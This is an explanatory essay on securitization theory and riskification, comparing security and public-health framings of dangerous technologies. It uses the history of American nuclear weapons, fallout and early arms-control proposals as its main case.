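# Securitization of a risk versus framing it as a public-health or environmental hazard

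## What it means to frame a technology as a security threat or as a health hazard

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They wrote about security in general, from armies to national identity to ecosystems. Later researchers have applied their ideas to dangerous technologies, including artificial intelligence.

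Governments can use national-security framing, which means presenting a dangerous technology as a matter of the nation's survival or power, usually against a rival state. With health or environmental framing, they present it as a source of harm to exposed people or ecosystems, and as a problem for regulators, courts or health agencies to handle. A common worry is that this choice has large consequences, because security language may lead governments to hand the technology to institutions that build more of it, while health language may lead them to restrict it.

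A nuclear explosion can be framed as a security threat or as a health hazard. If a government thinks of it as a weapon that a rival may get first, the danger is another state, and the experts on that danger are generals, intelligence officers and weapons physicists. The obvious remedy is to get the weapon sooner or to have more of it, and the government judges its success by comparing arsenals. Secrecy makes sense because anything published could help the rival.

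Suppose instead that the government thinks of the explosion as a source of fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after a test. Cows eat contaminated grass, radioactive iodine and strontium pass into their milk, and children drink it. The danger is the explosion itself, even if the government's own army sets it off. The relevant experts are pediatricians, radiation biologists and milk inspectors. The remedy is fewer explosions or cleaner food, success is measured by the radioactivity in milk or bone, and secrecy is a hindrance.

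Both descriptions are accurate, and different ministries in the same government can use them at the same time. Officials may or may not act as each description suggests.

### The parts of a securitization

The Copenhagen School starts from the speech act, an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Some utterances perform an action as well as describe it. A person who says "I promise," for example, has thereby made a promise. Ole Wæver applied this idea to security in his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that when a representative of the state utters the word "security" about a development, that person claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

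Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, turned securitization into a framework with five main parts. The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares that something faces a threat to its existence, usually someone influential, such as a minister or a senior officer. The *referent object* is what the actor wants to protect, and it must have a recognized claim to survival. Often it is the state, but it can be a national or religious community, an economy, a species or the planet's climate. The *existential threat* is the danger to that object's survival. *Extraordinary measures* are steps the actor wants to take outside the usual rules, such as using force, keeping programs secret, taking special powers or suspending rights. The *audience* is the people the actor has to persuade.

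In the nuclear case, a defense minister (the actor) might tell the cabinet and the legislature (the audience) that the nation (the referent object) will not survive if an enemy alone has the bomb (the threat), and ask for a secret program with its own budget (the measures).

So far the minister has only made a *securitizing move*, an attempt to securitize the issue. In the 1998 framework, an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If the legislature is unpersuaded and sends the request through the ordinary budget process, the move has failed, however alarming the speech.

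How dangerous something is does not determine whether it is securitized. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people each year, yet societies accept them as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) similarly argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that an issue is securitized when someone persuades people that it is a threat, whether or not the state's survival is at stake. Conversely, a technology could be capable of killing millions and still be left to a licensing board.

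The audience is the weakest part of the framework, as Wæver has conceded. It is unclear who has to agree and how an observer would know that they had. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, describes several attempts to fix this. One approach separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Another separates moral support from a formal mandate. The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows why the second distinction is needed. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but Parliament's vote for the war was enough. Some scholars therefore look for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers the government to act and which may be only a handful of people in the case of a secret weapons program.

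### From unpoliticized to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a range from non-political to politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with non-political issues, and few people debate them. Governments handle politicized issues through public policy, making decisions, allocating money and arguing in the open under established procedures. On securitized issues, leaders claim that survival is at stake in order to step outside those procedures.

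Issues move along the range over time. A new technique may begin as a laboratory curiosity, become politicized when legislators argue over its funding or licensing, and become securitized if leaders persuade the relevant people that a rival's possession of it would be fatal. A technology that starts out in a weapons laboratory may never go through the politicized stage. Moving an issue out of emergency handling and back into normal politics is called *desecuritization*, which the Copenhagen School generally preferred as a long-run aim.

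Where an issue falls on this range affects who handles it. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) use education policy as an example of the ordinary case, which follows familiar legislative procedures. A securitized problem instead goes through more opaque channels that political executives and security agencies control. Many scholars consider securitization undesirable because it moves power away from democratic procedure.

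### Threats to humanity as a whole

Securitization theory at first dealt mostly with what its founders call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They focused on this level because such groups easily see each other as threats, and because a speaker who wants to defend something larger, such as the human species, has trouble finding an audience that can act on the appeal. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) returned to what lies above the middle level and introduced *macrosecuritization*, in which the referent object is larger than the state. A macrosecuritization can also organize many smaller securitizations around a central danger, as when governments on each side of the Cold War fitted their local quarrels into one global contest.

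In the Cold War example, rival camps each defend their own way of life. For dangerous technologies, the more important version of securitization takes humanity as a whole as the referent object. It adds a third description of the nuclear explosion to the two above, as the start of a war that could end civilization. A speaker who uses this description talks about survival and urgency, as the defense minister does, but the threat is now the weapon itself, and a larger national arsenal would not obviously help.

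"Security language" is too broad a category. A general who warns of a rival's bomb and a physicist who warns of human extinction are both making securitizing moves, but they may want opposite policies. The two kinds of move can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, note that they often conflict, because competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires.

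### Risk as a different kind of politics

Many public dangers have no attacker. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) calls the politics that deals with them *riskification*, which means presenting an issue as a set of conditions that could lead to harm and that call for long-term precaution. Corry distinguishes threat politics, which deals with direct causes of harm such as an enemy's missile, from risk politics, which deals with what makes harm possible, such as a town's exposure to flooding or a laboratory's poor ventilation.

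Because threats and risks have different causes, they call for different remedies. People try to repel a threat. With a risk there is nothing to repel, so they try to change the conditions that make harm possible, usually through permanent programs that make the exposed people or places less vulnerable. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, add that threats and risks also differ in timing. A threat has a clearly defined source and requires immediate action, while harm from a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date. Deterrence is a response to threats, while monitoring and planning are responses to risks.

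Risk politics also differs from ordinary bargaining. In normal politics, a legislature may compromise between cleaner milk and cheaper milk. A precautionary regulator sets the permitted level of a contaminant well below the dose known to cause harm and keeps that margin even when it is expensive. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard et al., 2023) compares the three kinds of politics in climate policy, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later adapted the comparison for AI. A condensed version follows.

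| | Threat politics | Risk politics | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Direct, existential harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that people can measure and adjust |
| What it demands | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best overall balance among competing goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

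Scholars disagree about how to label the middle column. Corry argues that risk politics is distinct from securitization. Barquet and colleagues treat risk politics as a softer form of securitization, on a scale between normal policymaking and the classical emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitization". Corry's usage is clearer for comparing outcomes because it reserves "securitization" for cases where someone claims that survival is at stake and asks for exceptional measures.

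Risk politics is not necessarily gentler or more democratic than security politics. Barquet and colleagues point out that technical experts tend to conduct it far from public view, and that an image of constant, everyday danger can justify wide control over a population.

### Health language can be security language

Choosing between a security and a health framing is different from choosing between a threat and a risk framing, so a health framing does not always mean risk politics. The first choice is about the kind of harm, such as military defeat, cancer or a poisoned river, while the second is about the kind of politics that a speaker asks for.

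Epidemics illustrate the difference. A health ministry may treat influenza as a standing risk, with surveillance, vaccine stocks and hospital planning. A head of government who declares a new virus a threat to the nation's survival, closes the borders and sends in soldiers is making a securitizing move. Even a single episode can be hard to classify. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and mask rules of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of risk politics, on the grounds that the authorities explained these serious interventions openly and the public saw them as legitimate. A critic could reply that rule by emergency decree closely resembles the 1998 definition of securitization. Severity alone does not settle the question, which also depends on how officials justified the measures and whether they suspended the ordinary rules.

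Environmental harm can also be framed as a security problem, and Wæver warned in 1995 that this label still evokes an image of threat and defense. Conversely, a defense ministry that spends twenty years making its supply lines less fragile is practicing risk politics on a military subject.

### Four questions for testing the claim

With these distinctions, the more exact claim is that when the relevant audience accepts a national-security framing of a dangerous technology, the defense establishment takes charge of the technology and builds it, while governments limit the technology if the audience accepts a health or environmental framing. Four questions make this claim testable against individual cases.

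1. **Which agency gains charge?** The claim predicts the defense establishment in the first case: armed forces, defense ministries, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and their contractors. In the second it predicts civilian regulators, courts or health agencies.
2. **How much is built?** A build-up is public money, staff or legal authority that a government uses to develop or acquire the technology.
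3. **What is limited?** A limit is a binding rule that forbids, caps, delays or conditions the technology's development or use. Speeches and voluntary pledges do not count.
4. **Does the limit bind the military?** A rule may cover companies, universities and hospitals and leave the armed forces free to carry on.

A government can restrict a technology while expanding its own use of it. For example, it might forbid its companies to export the technology to a rival while doubling its own military spending on it. The export ban is a real limit, but anyone who counted only the rules would miss the build-up and mistake the case for restraint. Similarly, a health framing might lead to a strict safety law that exempts defense work, so the limit may not apply to the user with the most dangerous version.

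Some combinations of framing and response would contradict the claim. Two rivals that fear each other's arsenals might sign a treaty that caps both. Fear of a disease might lead a health agency to fund a large research program on dangerous pathogens, which would be a build-up under a health framing.

Timing also matters, since a defense ministry that already owns a technology will naturally talk about it in defense terms, and in that case control came before the framing. Because audience acceptance is hard to observe, some researchers take a change of policy as the sign that securitization has happened. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses this practice and finds it difficult to apply. Using it here would be circular, because the framing is supposed to explain the policy. Evidence that the audience accepted the framing has to come from elsewhere, such as votes, polls or records of what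 officials told one another before they decided.

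## The theoretical case that security framing leads to building, and the objections

The argument that security language leads governments to build weapons grew partly out of a dispute about the environment. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers, activists and politicians began to call environmental damage a threat to national security, hoping to give it the urgency and money that governments reserve for military dangers. Several theorists replied that treating it as a security issue would also bring in soldiers, secrecy and nationalism. Later claims about dangerous technologies build on their reasoning, although pollution and weapons differ in ways that matter to the argument.

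### The dispute over environmental security

In everyday speech, security means being safe. In international politics, according to Wæver, it names a narrower activity in which states threaten each other, challenge each other's sovereignty and defend their independence. Over the twentieth century the name of this activity changed from war to defense to security, and its military side became less prominent, but Wæver argued that its core stayed the same. When a minister calls polluted water a security problem, listeners look for an attacker and expect the state to provide a defense.

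Wæver based the next step of his argument on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. A government goes to war for political reasons, but once the fighting starts it has to fight to win, because holding back would also sacrifice its political aim. Each side's effort forces a greater effort from the other, so the first rule for both is to commit everything they have. Wæver thought this pattern could extend to non-military contests. If people come to see an issue as deciding whether the state survives, it takes priority over everything else, because a state that does not survive cannot deal with any other issue.

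The people who run the state also decide what counts as such a test, and Wæver warned that they can easily use this power for their own purposes. His main example is Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous, which gave them a standing excuse for repression. The example shows elites using security language to hold on to power, but it doesn't involve a race to build anything.

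Wæver collected several objections from other scholars to treating the environment as a security issue. Barry Buzan pointed out that environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security politics deals with opponents who have a will of their own. Other objections were that the security label encourages people to blame foreigners and overlook their own pollution, and that it favors the status quo even where it should change. Wæver also quoted Richard Moss, who argued that the label prompts centralized responses from powerful state organizations, because governments that face organized violence empower their armies and intelligence services. Moss feared that environmental policy could become militarized. Wæver leaned toward Buzan's alternative of treating the environment as an economic matter and making producers, consumers and tax officials count the damage as a cost.

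Daniel Deudney made a similar case in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and in a shorter article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He listed four differences between environmental damage and organized violence. First, they are different kinds of harm. Disease and accidents also kill, but nobody calls them security threats. Second, pollution is not particularly national, because it often crosses borders or has its perpetrators and victims in the same country. Third, environmental damage is almost always unintentional. Fourth, the organizations that deal with the two have little in common. Military organizations are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, use expensive, specialized technology, and train their staff to kill and destroy. Environmental repair involves everyone, because it means changing how people build houses, farm land and treat waste.

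Deudney also doubted that the alarm would last. He argued that a mobilized public soon loses patience and that programs rushed out in a crisis are often bad, citing the synthetic-fuels program from the 1970s energy crisis. Yet he could already point to a case where money had followed the use of security language. Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal from Sam Nunn, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

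Moss and Deudney both argued that an army is the wrong tool for environmental problems such as saving a forest. The trouble with a dangerous technology is that an army may be a very suitable tool. A government that fears a rival's missiles can acquire its own, but it has no equivalent response to soil erosion. Extending the argument of the early 1990s to technology therefore requires the additional premise that a state can own the thing it fears and expects to be safer for owning it. Buzan's point about intention then has the opposite implication, because a rival with a weapons program does act intentionally.

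### From a named rival to an arms race

The full argument has six steps. Some come from the Copenhagen School, and others from its allies or from writers who later applied the theory.

1. A speaker names a rival. The danger is now that a particular state will have the technology, where before it was the technology itself. States easily cast each other in this role, as Buzan and Wæver noted in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, but their theory does not require a rival.
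2. The government puts a defense agency in charge, since protecting the country from rivals is that agency's job. Wæver expected the state to take a leading role but did not specify which part of it. Moss and Deudney supplied the soldiers and intelligence officers.
3. The agency makes the work secret. The Copenhagen School counts secrecy among the extraordinary measures that securitization can justify, and Deudney described it as a standing habit of military organizations.
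4. The government spends money to match or beat the rival. Wæver's use of Clausewitz implies a maximum effort, but a state could put that effort into shelters, inspections or diplomacy. The idea that it will acquire the feared technology is mostly a later addition. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on AI policy, makes the connection by arguing that national securitization favors military force and deterrence.
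5. Critics lose influence. The Copenhagen School asserts this directly. Rita Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) lists a loss of democracy and of open political debate among the consequences that the school expects from securitization. Where the subject is a technology, secrecy adds to the effect, because outside scientists cannot check claims about data that they are not allowed to see.
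6. The rival responds. The school also expects a *security dilemma*, in which the steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe, so that it arms too. The rival's new program then seems to confirm the original warning, which makes the next round of spending easier to justify.

Spending to match the rival is the decisive step, and it has the least support in the original theory. A government could name a rival, put its defense ministry in charge, classify everything and then decide that an inspection treaty was the best protection. The argument also has six steps, and if each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about a quarter of cases. A build-up is probably more likely than that, since the steps support one another and not all of them are needed. An open program with vocal critics can still produce weapons,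 and secrecy and the exclusion of critics mainly make a program harder to stop.

After the Cold War, framing the environment as a security issue gave American defense agencies a role in environmental policy, but they had no rival's arsenal to match, and the chain from security framing to building stopped early. According to a Wilson Center report on the debate, the Clinton administration created a Defense Department office for "Environmental Security" and a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council. Floyd studied the policy from 1993 to 2009 and found that the administration's actions fell short of its talk of an existential threat. She concluded that the policy benefited those who had made the security claims more than the American people, whom it was supposed to protect. Under George W. Bush, the issues almost disappeared from the agenda. Floyd later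 told the University of Birmingham that "environmental security" might mean only that the military is adopting green practices.

### From exposed people to a ban

No school of international relations has worked out the opposite argument, that health or environmental framing leads to restriction, in comparable detail. Corry's theory of risk politics comes closest, but it predicts precaution in general, which could mean better monitoring or stronger buildings as easily as a ban. The rest of the argument comes from how health regulation ordinarily works.

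In a hypothetical case, a factory's solvent leaks into a town's wells. A doctor or a residents' group first identifies the exposed people, who have a reason to complain and can be pictured in a newspaper. Researchers then measure how much solvent the residents have drunk and compare their illnesses with those of people elsewhere. If illness rises with exposure, the researchers can estimate the dose at which harm becomes unacceptable. A regulator with the legal power to forbid makes that dose a binding limit. The residents can also sue, even if the regulator refuses to act, and the prospect of paying damages makes other firms more careful even where no rule applies.

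These steps tend to open a subject to public scrutiny, because measurement requires data that outsiders can check and courts can force a company to hand over documents. People can explain the harm without invoking a foreign rival, and owning more of the solvent would not make anyone safer.

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy suggested that the American response to the loss of the ozone layer was effective partly because people saw it as a public-health and chemical hazard. He thought that a security label would not have changed the analysis or the remedy, and might have made action harder by drawing attention to the costs.

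The chain breaks most easily at measurement. Some harms take decades to appear, and others are too thinly spread for a study to detect. A catastrophe that has not happened yet has no patients to examine and no plaintiffs, which is a serious gap for technologies whose worst effects lie in the future. Even when researchers have measured a harm, an industry can dispute the figures, pay for other studies and ask the regulator to wait for certainty. This tactic works better when the regulator must prove danger than when the company must prove safety, since in the second case doubt favors the regulator.

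A regulator can also be too weak. It may have the power only to advise, or the law may exempt the armed forces from its rules. Sometimes a government protects the exposed people and leaves the source alone, for example by piping clean water into a town while the factory keeps polluting. Moss, who criticized centralized military responses, also thought that a central regulatory agency was usually not the most efficient answer to environmental problems, especially global ones. He and Deudney both opposed the security label, but neither predicted that a health label would produce bans.

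Opponents of a limit can also use the language of security. Corry and McLaren (2023), in *Our way of life is not up for negotiation!*, describe a way of talking about climate change that presents climate policies, rather than warming, as the threat to the survival of a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. If this argument succeeds, people see the proposed limit as the emergency.

### Whether the words make the difference

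Both chains begin with a description, and critics of the Copenhagen School doubt that descriptions have so much power. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that Wæver, by relying on Austin's theory of speech acts, gave the audience too small a role. If saying "security" is itself the act, the audience's response doesn't matter, but in practice speakers have to negotiate with listeners who may refuse. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, extended the criticism to the wider context. He found little in the framework to explain why some warnings resonate with some communities and others do not.

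In one of McDonald's examples, the Australian government used its military in August 2001 to stop the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum seekers at sea, while the country's leaders described asylum seekers as an immediate threat. McDonald argued that asylum seekers may have become a security matter gradually, through routine practice, well before the dramatic speeches that make the episode look like a textbook securitization. Australia had already set up detention centers for asylum seekers, and a nationalist politician, Pauline Hanson, had been campaigning against immigration since the 1990s. A weapons program could similarly begin with years of laboratory work before anyone gives a speech about a rival.

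In another example, the Brazilian government used to regard the intact Amazon rainforest as a threat to the country, but in the late 1980s it came to regard the forest as a part of Brazil that needed protection. McDonald did not count this as desecuritization because he thought the government was still thinking about security but had changed its idea of what security was. If he is right, a security framing can favor limits where people understand security as the preservation of something they value. *Meaning of security* makes the related point that states pass laws to protect wetlands, endangered species and heritage languages, and that people can sensibly speak of the security of all these things.

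Wæver replies in his chapter by separating the everyday sense of security, which can apply to a wetland, from the practice of national security, which has its own professionals, habits and history. His reply is convincing for a defense minister addressing a legislature about an enemy, but less so for Brazil, where a national government changed its mind about a matter of national territory.

The objections narrow the theoretical claim. National-security framing should favor a build-up where the audience already associates security with military defense and where a defense agency is ready to act. Health framing also depends on context, and can achieve little where the regulator has no inspectors or the courts refuse to hear claims against the state.

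### Whether military value explains both

Military usefulness could produce both the security framing and the build-up. If a new technology would plainly help an army win battles, generals will talk about it as a security matter and legislatures will fund it. An observer who sees the talk first and the spending afterward may conclude that the talk caused the spending. Health framing has the same problem. When a substance has little military or commercial value, or has a cheap substitute, officials can call it a hazard and ban it without giving up much.

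The political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers so often fail to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity, made this objection more precise. In his dissertation abstract, which appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he named three factors that influence which account of a danger prevails: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the power and interests of domestic advocates, and the beliefs of political leaders. If he is right, framing is itself an outcome of these conditions, and fear of a rival outweighs fear of a catastrophe when they favor it.

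Institutions also adopt whatever language suits their interests. Wæver noticed that security establishments distrusted talk of nonmilitary threats during the 1980s, when it implied that armies were receiving too large a share of resources. After 1989 the same establishments took up the idea because they needed a new purpose and their analysts needed jobs.

A defender of the claim that security framing leads to building can answer that nobody knows the military value of most new technologies when governments first decide what to do with them. Officials have to guess, and a story about a rival can determine what they guess. Security framing may also be necessary even if deeper interests drive it, since a legislature may not fund a program that nobody has justified to it.

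If framing has an effect of its own, advocates could prevent a build-up by choosing their words carefully, but if it only passes on the effect of interests, new words will accomplish little until those interests change. To find out which is true, researchers need to compare cases where the framing differs but the military value and the institutions are much the same, such as periods in which one government described the same technology differently.

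### Good results and shared protection

Floyd accepts that securitization can change what governments do but denies that the change is always for the worse. She points out that the Copenhagen School itself judges securitization by its consequences, and that conflict and security dilemmas do not always follow. Suspending ordinary democratic procedure is a decisive objection to securitization only for someone who values that procedure above everything else. Someone who cares most about human well-being could accept securitization if it benefits people in general rather than officials.

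Floyd's later theory of just securitization, set out in *Symposium introduction*, turned this position into a series of tests modeled on the ethics of war. Before anyone may securitize an issue, there must be an objective existential threat. The thing that needs protecting must serve basic human needs and, if it is a political order, must respect the needs of outsiders. The securitizing actor must sincerely intend to protect it, the expected good must be greater than the expected harm, and securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. The last test would often be hard for a technological build-up to pass. If the build-up provokes a matching program and the country ends up no safer, a treaty might have worked better.

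The criminologist Ian Loader, who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that such tests can restrain anyone, because weighing evidence and comparing possible futures takes time, and people who make security claims insist that there is none. He would put more effort into making ordinary politics capable of handling danger, so that emergency measures have less appeal. Floyd acknowledges that no real case may ever have met her standard.

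Her argument is moral, and it leaves the causal chain mostly intact. A government that faces an aggressive rival might be right to undertake a build-up, but it is still a build-up even if the results are good. Her test about outsiders does, however, point to an outcome that the chain omits, *positive linkage*, in which a measure that a state takes in its own interest also protects others. A government may put better locks on its warheads because it worries about thieves and mutinous officers, but the locks also make its enemies safer. Rivals that guard their stocks of a dangerous pathogen help each other in the same way, even if they don't trust each other.

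Wæver described something similar in the diplomacy over German unification. The major powers each feared that the process might slip out of control, so they took account of one another's concerns and held back, and they called this self-restraint security. Deudney found another example in dams on shared rivers, which are expensive and easy to destroy, so hostile neighbors that depend on them have less reason to attack each other.

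Whether linkage is positive depends on what the state fears. Rivals usually share a fear of accidents, theft or loss of control, and precautions against these help both sides. A state that fears falling behind can feel safer only by gaining on its rival, which makes the rival feel less safe. Even a defensive measure can have this effect, as when one country's missile shield makes another doubt that its missiles would get through.

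### Speaking for all of humanity

A speaker can also describe a risk as a threat to humanity without naming a rival. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework for security policy on this basis. Its aim is the survival of humanity, its main actors are states and global political institutions, and its methods include mutual restraint and resilience.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, object that the rest of security politics remains even without the rival. Somebody still has to decide who counts as humanity, what endangers it and which measures are acceptable. Hobson and Corry expect that power to follow existing international hierarchies, and they warn of "a global security elite" that pursues the interests of dominant states and presents them as everyone's. They suspect that Sears has applied the habits of national security to the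 planet.

They also object to using emergency politics against risks. An emergency over a specific threat can end when the threat does, but the conditions behind a risk are widespread and lasting, so emergency powers over them could become widespread and lasting too. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they see as leading to global surveillance and preventive policing of individuals.

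This danger differs from an arms race because a global elite might limit a technology very effectively while concentrating power in a few hands. The elite might also impose the limit on everyone else and keep the technology for itself, in which case an appeal to humanity would end in a build-up by the strongest states. Hobson and Corry point to a long record of violence in the name of humanity and civilization, but they do not describe a case in which securitizing humanity has produced such an elite. Sears's best defense is that he asked for mutual restraint, which would bind the strongest states too, but those states would have to agree to it.

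## Nuclear technology framed as a weapon, as fallout and as a reactor hazard

Americans argued about nuclear technology first as a weapon, then as a source of fallout, and then as a reactor hazard. The three disputes involved the same physics and the same system of government, and for most of the period a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), built the bombs, tracked the fallout and licensed the reactors. They are therefore easier to compare than disputes over missiles and pesticides, which differ in almost every respect.

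These cases still differ in more than their framing. A warhead can decide a war, while a test explosion or a power station cannot, so a government gives up much less by moving its tests underground than by scrapping its arsenal. The weapon framing also came first. The weapons program already had laboratories, contractors and a budget by the time anyone measured radioactivity in milk, and nobody can know what would have happened if concern about fallout had come first. Finally, politicians mixed the framings, sometimes within one speech.

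### The attempt at international control

The governments that had built the bomb made the first proposals to limit it. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to work out how to do this. These were early attempts at macrosecuritization on behalf of humanity.

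Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that policymakers wanted both to prevent destructive uses of nuclear technology and an arms race, and to share the technology's benefits widely. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, worked on this problem with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The U.S. State Department published their work as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

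The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country that owned one would always be close to a weapon. Inspectors would have to guess at its intentions, and its rivals would want their own plants as a precaution. The report therefore separated "safe" activities, such as research with small amounts of material, from "dangerous" ones, such as mining uranium and making plutonium. Nations could carry on the safe work, while an international Atomic Development Authority would own the fissile material and run the dangerous plants, which it would spread among many countries. If a government seized the plant on its soil, the seizure would clearly warn other countries and give them time to respond.

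Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. The version he presented on June 14, 1946, added punishments for violators and removed the Security Council veto in such cases. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. On June 19 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *1946 Archives*), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko responded by proposing a convention that would ban the weapons and require their destruction within three months, with controls to follow and the veto intact. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

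Probably neither side expected the negotiations to succeed. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article on Russian and Soviet policy, describes Stalin as using disarmament mainly for propaganda, and he had ordered a crash bomb program in August 1945. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, in the middle of the negotiations.

Congress then rejected a bill that scientists feared would leave the army in control, and in January 1947 a civilian commission, the AEC, took over the American program. Its first chair was Lilienthal, who had just proposed giving the dangerous plants to an international authority. The AEC still owned the weapons laboratories, kept its data secret by law and produced what the military said it needed, so its civilian status is weak evidence against the prediction that soldiers take charge. Civilian control affected who held the weapons more than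 how many the country made. The American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960.

It may also have affected their use. Bunk's *For Decades, a Treaty Contained the Threat of Nuclear Weapons* recounts a private meeting in July 1948 at which Truman told Lilienthal and several generals that the country should not use the bomb "unless we absolutely have to". Truman refused the military's request for custody of the weapons, although his successors later transferred most of them to the military.

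In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, warnings about the danger to humanity competed directly with fear of a Soviet bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide, and three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed going ahead. In January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work. He found the Soviet threat more persuasive than the warnings from experts inside the program.

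### Why governments kept the bomb

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how governments adopt such a dangerous technology and then become unable to give it up. It builds on Nathan Sears's work on failed macrosecuritizations and gives two reasons why this happens.

One obstacle to international control was early disagreement over whether the bomb called for it. In 1945 and 1946 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, and some wanted a world government. Others did not think the bomb endangered all of humanity, or did not think it called for such extraordinary measures. Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. The article connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, people cannot agree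 on how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. By the time hydrogen bombs had ended the disagreement about the danger, the United States' allies relied on its arsenal and its armed services had planned their wars around it.

The other reason is that the bomb seems useful. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but the next one far worse. If deterrence had, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the risk would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Each government gets the benefit now and passes most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations, and its successors face the same incentive. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) makes a similar argument from research on risk perception, comparing nuclear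 war to asteroids and hundred-year floods. Surveys from the 1980s fit this account. Many Americans expected that a nuclear war might kill them, but few named it among the country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they saw nothing they could do about it.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) offers a different explanation for the failure of the 1940s talks. The claim that the bomb might end humanity implies that humanity's time may be limited, but the system of sovereign states assumes that states will go on indefinitely. Policymakers who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the danger, coming to treat it as something humanity can live with forever. On this view, even a useless weapon would have been hard to abolish if abolition required a world authority, whereas the 2026 article's account implies that such a weapon would have been much easier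 to give up.

South Africa's case supports the second account. The country secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them without any world authority around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its government saw little further use for them. The arsenal was easy to abandon because it was small and unannounced and no allies depended on it, so the case also fits the argument about lock-in.

Both explanations weaken the claim that national-security framing caused the build-up. If the 2026 article is right, the bomb's apparent benefits would have attracted governments under almost any framing. Framing still mattered early on, when people disagreed about the danger, because a government may be quite sure that it has a rival even if it is unsure how dangerous a weapon is.

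### From Bikini to the milk supply

On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test code-named Castle Bravo. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, whose people developed burns and lost their hair. The navy evacuated them two days after the test. Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

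The accident made people think of nuclear tests as dangerous in themselves. The people exposed were citizens of an American ally and residents of islands the United States governed, and no enemy had attacked them. In April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. A petition started by women in a Tokyo neighborhood collected more than 30 million signatures.

Attention then turned to strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. It behaves chemically like calcium, so the strontium in milk lodges in children's growing bones. The AEC had been studying it since 1953 in a secret program, Project Sunshine, which collected human bones from many countries, often without the families' knowledge. Researchers from the program reported in 1957 that young children had several times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as adults.

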